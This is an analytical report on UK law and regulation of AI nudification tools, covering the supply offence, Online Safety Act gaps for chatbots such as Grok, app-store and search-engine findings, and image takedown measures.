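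When these reports appeared, the offence of creating a fake nude of an adult was not yet in force. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, but it had weaker powers over the Grok chatbot than over the social network. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the Online Safety Act applied to a chatbot that searched the internet, produced pornography or worked inside a social network. An image that a chatbot generated for one user was generally outside the Act unless it was pornographic. Ofcom acknowledged that it did not have enough power to act against Grok's undressing feature.

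The planned ban looked unlikely to help. Kendall had written to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, saying it would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to generate fake nudes without consent. MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026) reports Onwurah's warning that this might leave out multi-purpose systems such as Grok. If the Act had used the words "sole purpose", a developer could also have avoided the ban by adding an unrelated photo filter.

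Section 99, as Parliament passed it, is broader and does not require making fake nudes to be a tool's only or main purpose. A prosecutor could argue that a company which knows its image editor undresses people, leaves the feature on and charges for it is supplying the editor for that use, even if the editor has other uses. The company would answer that a reasonable person sees a chatbot as a tool for answering questions and editing pictures, and that misuse by some customers does not change its purpose. The company's argument looks stronger for a chatbot as a whole, but the prosecutor's looks stronger for a separate feature that the company advertises for sexual images. Developers cannot be sure which tools the section covers until a court rules on such a case.

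The all-reasonable-steps defence comes close to Miller's earlier demand for safe design, because it rewards developers who build in safeguards. But only someone who would otherwise be guilty needs a defence, so if the offence does not apply to general-purpose tools, the defence gives their makers no incentive to add safeguards.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a similar criticism of the parallel offence on child abuse images. On 2 March he told the Lords that the bill would prohibit models designed to produce such images, but not general-purpose models that users could "easily" manipulate into producing them (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). He supported an amendment by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, which he called a safeguard against a culture of "innovation first, safety later". End Violence Against Women's *Survivors and campaigners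 welcome new deepfake law* calls for "a real ban of nudification tools", without loopholes and based on regulation as well as criminal law.

The government replied that a different law would deal with Grok. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told the Commons on 14 April that ministers were taking a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots not yet covered by it. Chatbots that allow people to create and share intimate images without consent would have to remove that content proactively or face action from Ofcom. Together with the supply offence, she said in the debate, as published on Parallel Parliament, this would amount to "an effective ban on nudification tools". The government had also promised to make creating and requesting such images priority offences, which platforms must take active steps to keep away from their users.

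Dividing the work this way is sensible. The threat of prison suits someone who sells an undressing app, but it is a clumsy way to govern a chatbot with many lawful uses. A regulator can demand specific changes to the chatbot and fine a company that refuses. Jones's phrase still promised too much. A power to extend the Act imposes no duty on any chatbot until ministers use it. Images can also be removed only after somebody has made them, whereas Miller had asked in 2021 for products that would not make them. Whether chatbots have to meet that standard depends on the rules that ministers and Ofcom write.

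The European Union's own ban has applied since 2 December 2026, five months after the offence in England and Wales took effect. A British company that sells a nudification tool to customers in France is now subject to both laws, because section 99 also applies to what British companies do abroad.

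## App stores, search engines and the removal of images

People often reach nudification tools through other companies' services, such as search engines and app stores. Miller seems to have said much less about these companies than about the tools' developers. In her December 2021 speech, she complained that anyone could download the apps to a phone without having to use the dark net. This implies criticism of app stores, but her main demand in the speech was for new sexual offences.

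At the Online Safety Bill committee's sitting of 7 June 2022, one member said the bill would end the myth that social media and search engines are not responsible for their content. The member argued that even if they do not publish everything on their sites, their use of algorithms makes them "the editors at the very least". The transcript on Parallel Parliament omits speakers' names, but the member was probably Miller. The speaker also asked for better support for victims and was shocked that companies giving evidence did not know what was harmful. Twitter had told Miller something similar two weeks earlier.

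Another MP, apparently from the Scottish National Party, asked whether Apple's App Store and Google Play would count as search engines, because they curate apps, or as user-to-user services, because each app belongs to the developer who uploaded it.

### What the law requires of them

The Online Safety Act requires search engines to assess the risk that people will find illegal content through them and to take proportionate steps to reduce it. App stores do not have these duties. ISD explains that the Act covers them only as "ancillary services", which support regulated services but do not have to carry out these risk assessments.

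The duty on search engines also has a gap, because it covers illegal content, which does not necessarily include the tools used to make it. Philp, the minister, told the committee in 2022 that platforms would have to consider whether they directed users to illegal content on other sites. But offering a nudification tool was not a crime until 29 June 2026, so a link to one did not clearly count as directing users to illegal content. The new supply offence makes it easier to argue that such a link does. The offence might also apply to an app store that knowingly keeps offering an undressing app, although a store that removed the app as soon as it learned what the app did could argue that it was only a host.

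Section 215 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the secretary of state amend the Act to regulate app stores. Ofcom must first report on how children use the stores, and the secretary of state must conclude from the report that there is a material risk of significant harm to children. Section 161 requires Ofcom to assess how well the stores check users' ages and whether more checks would make children safer.

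Ofcom published its report on 29 October 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log of the Act's implementation, Ofcom concluded that app stores could make more use of highly effective age checks and offer better parental controls. The first condition for using the power had therefore been met, but the government had made no firm decision about regulating the stores.

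Age checks would do little to protect most of the women Miller spoke about. The checks might stop a 13-year-old boy from downloading an app to make fake nude images of his classmates, but a grown man who wanted to make them of a colleague would pass.

Ministers had been slow to act on the stores. In October 2025 an MP asked what the technology department was doing to ban nudification apps from app stores. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied on 7 November that the government had legislated against creating the images and, on the tools, was "looking into this closely". His answer, published on Parallel Parliament, does not mention app stores. The law he cited against creating the images did not take effect for another three months.

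### What researchers found in the app stores

Google Play's rules explicitly prohibit apps that claim to undress people. Apple's rules banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material", which should have excluded most of these apps. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that investigates large technology companies, spent much of 2026 testing whether the two companies enforced their rules. In January it reported 55 nudification apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. After TTP and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, each removed more than two dozen apps.

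TTP then tested whether the stores' own search functions were leading people to the apps, and published the results in April as *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. Researchers opened new accounts, entered seven search terms, including "nudify", "deepnude" and "face swap", and downloaded the first ten results for each. They then tried to use the apps to undress women in AI-generated photographs, so that no real person was involved. Of the 46 different apps returned by Apple's searches, 18 (39%) could show the woman nude or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 (41%) on Google Play.

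Apple's and Google's app stores also suggested searches and sold adverts that led to nudification apps. When a researcher typed only "AI NS", Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw". NSFW stands for "not safe for work", a common label for sexual material. Apple's suggestions led to nine nudification apps and Google's to two. In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an advert for a nudification app, and Apple sells and places those adverts itself. Google showed a scrolling row of sponsored apps, including one that invited customers to upload "a photo of a real person" and have AI remove the clothes.

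These findings support the "editors" argument better than any evidence available in 2022. A company might not know what each app in its store can do, but it influences what customers see when it suggests a search or sells the top place in the results. Both companies also earned money from the apps, through adverts and their share of subscriptions.

Apple declined to comment on the April findings but removed 15 apps. Google removed seven and said it investigates reported violations. Neither company explained why its search function pointed to the apps. Some developers said they had not known what their products could do. One app in Apple's store used the Grok model to make a topless picture, although Grok's own app refused such requests when TTP tested it. Its Tokyo-based developer said they had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content and tightened the settings.

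The apps had 483 million downloads in total and had earned more than $122 million. The download figure covers each app's lifetime worldwide, and many people probably wanted an ordinary photo editor or face swap, so it does not show how many people have used a nudification tool. TTP also defined the problem broadly. Some of the apps it criticised would not produce a nude but would put the woman in a bikini, and the researchers judged some paid apps by their sample pictures.

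A face-swapping app can make a fake nude without an undressing feature. In TTP's tests, the researchers supplied a picture of a naked woman, and the app only had to put another face on it without blocking the request.

### Why the searches gave different results

In March, ISD searched both app stores for terms that people commonly use to promote nudification tools and found numerous apps. It repeated the searches in June and found none. ISD did not specify which country's stores it had searched, but it concluded that both companies had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people.

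In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple removed several apps after the legal action, according to Pal (2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). But in October, TTP reported finding 135 nudification apps, more than in either of its earlier studies.

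Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) contains the most likely explanation. By then, both stores were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". Searching for only those words finds nothing, whether the store has removed the apps or only blocked the words. TTP also tried less explicit phrases, such as "AI photo editor", "AI try on" and "AI kiss". It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 results for each.

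The ISD and TTP results can therefore both be correct. An app listed as a photo editor will not appear in a search for undressing apps, even if it undresses people in images on request. ISD had warned that general-purpose apps remained available and that keyword searches would not be enough to find them.

The wider search also helps explain the jump in downloads. The 135 apps had been downloaded 5.5 billion times, more than 11 times the April figure, and had $3.9 billion in revenue. A search for "AI photo editor" returns popular apps that people mostly use for other things, so the increase does not mean that nudification grew 11-fold in six months.

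TTP ran the October test with four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy in the United States, two on each store. One account in each pair had parental controls switched on, limiting it to apps rated suitable for that age. The controls made little difference, and all four accounts could download dozens of nudification apps. Both companies base age ratings on what developers say about their own products, so a developer who does not mention an app's sexual features can get a rating suitable for children. Apps that the stores later removed kept working on phones that already had them.

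Three days after TTP asked Apple for comment, the company added an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rules on hidden features. Apple blamed developers who add such capabilities after it has reviewed their apps, a practice it called "bait-and-switch". Google said it had suspended offending apps and restricted related search terms.

Apple's explanation soon gained some support when, in November, researchers described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools but revealed a deepfake interface after installation. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The total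 also includes websites and apps in Google's store, so these figures don't show that Apple ignored the other 380 or so.

Disguise is a less convincing excuse for app stores' approval of many of the apps TTP tested in April. One, Best Body AI, removed a woman's top after a researcher highlighted her clothes and typed "remove all clothes". An Apple reviewer could have discovered this ability by doing the same, unless the developer added it after the review.

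### Search engines

Most of the evidence on search engines comes from ISD, which tested Google, Bing and Yahoo, the three most widely used in the UK. A simple search returned links to nudification tools on the first page of all three. Articles recommending particular apps ranked near the top, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet.

ISD also estimated how people arrived at the ten most popular nudification websites. From December 2025 to February 2026, the sites had 161 million visits, about 3.1 million of them from the UK. Unpaid search results accounted for 40.3 million visits, or 25%, about seven times as many as social media. British law already covers search engines. But just over half the visits were direct, for example by people who typed in an address they already knew, and removing the sites from search results would not stop those visits.

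ISD then asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused. They included Google's Gemini, even though Google's search engine was returning links to the tools. A search engine is harder to restrict than a chatbot because people also use it to find news and research about nudification. Still, Google could demote pages that rank "the best" undressing apps without hiding news reports.

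### Getting images taken down

Even if every search engine and app store blocked the tools, the images people had already made would remain online. Miller raised this in her 2023 reply to the AI white paper, writing that victims who contacted the Revenge Porn Helpline wanted the images removed above all else.

Miller gave the example of Abdul Elahi, who was sentenced to 32 years in prison in December 2021 for sexually blackmailing hundreds of people. The helpline had reported 150,000 items connected with the case, but 15,000 of them had led to no action. Miller said this was because British internet providers considered the images lawful and would not block them as they blocked illegal material. A victim of a fake nude image could face the same refusal, although Elahi's case involved blackmail rather than nudification.

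Miller thought her proposed offences of taking and making intimate images would help. She argued that an image would be unlawful if nobody could show consent, and that this "could open the door" to blocking. That does not necessarily follow, because the law can punish someone for making or sharing a picture without making possession of it illegal, as it is for images of child abuse. Elahi's conviction had not been enough to get the images blocked.

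The Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. In September Ofcom said it would consult by the end of 2026 on adding the requirement to its codes of practice, which set out how companies can comply. The rule gives victims the definite right to expect removal that Miller had asked for. But it does not directly address the problem in her example, where internet providers, not the platforms hosting the images, refused to act. It also depends on somebody finding and reporting the image, and other people can copy it before the 48 hours are up.

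Another measure is meant to stop copies from reappearing. Since 30 September 2026 Ofcom has expected certain higher-risk platforms and large search engines to use hash matching, or something equally effective, against intimate images. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a known picture, which a service can compare with uploads. The method was already well established for child abuse images. Susie Hargreaves, then head of the IWF, told a Commons committee in October 2021 that the organisation was assessing and hashing two million of them from a national police database.

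Miller had similarly suggested in 2023 that the AI used to identify victims of child abuse could find intimate images of adults so that platforms could remove them. Hash matching is more limited because it relies on the fingerprints of images that someone has already reported. A nudification tool can make another fake nude of the same woman in seconds, and the new image may not match any stored fingerprint.

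Ofcom has begun to enforce the new expectation. By late October it had contacted 25 services it considered high risk, according to Reed Smith. Several were adopting StopNCII, a system that shares hashes of intimate images, and several others had blocked users in the UK. A victim's pictures can stay online for everyone else after such a block, though it may satisfy the regulator. On 26 October Ofcom opened investigations into an image host and a content-sharing site, which it declined to name because of their nature.

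### Using fines to support victims

Miller also wanted companies that broke the rules to pay for helping victims. In June 2022 she asked the bill committee whether the fees companies paid to Ofcom could fund specialist support. The bill limited those fees to Ofcom's own costs, so she proposed putting part of the money from fines into a fund for victims' organisations, on the principle that the polluter pays. She said the Revenge Porn Helpline faced growing demand and operated "a little hand to mouth".

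Philp agreed to pass the idea to the Treasury but expected it to object. Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Debates between Maria Miller and Chris Philp* records his reasons. Under the bill, fines would go into the government's general funds, and the Treasury preferred to allocate such money in spending reviews, where it could weigh all demands together. Income from fines was also unpredictable. It might be billions of pounds one year and nothing the next, and if the law worked as intended, companies would obey it and pay no fines. The government was already spending more than £300 million that year on support for victims.

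Unpredictable income is a good reason not to fund a helpline entirely from fines, but a weaker reason to reject Miller's fund, which could have saved money from good years for bad ones or paid for extra staff on top of a regular grant. The sums may also be much smaller than Philp imagined. The fines in two cases that Reed Smith recorded in September 2026, mostly for failing to check the ages of pornography users, totalled £810,000. This is less than 0.3% of the victims' budget Philp cited, but it could make a real difference to a helpline with what Miller called "a small team with limited resources".

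Miller included the proposal in her November 2022 amendments and again in her reply to the white paper. Ministers do not appear to have taken it up.
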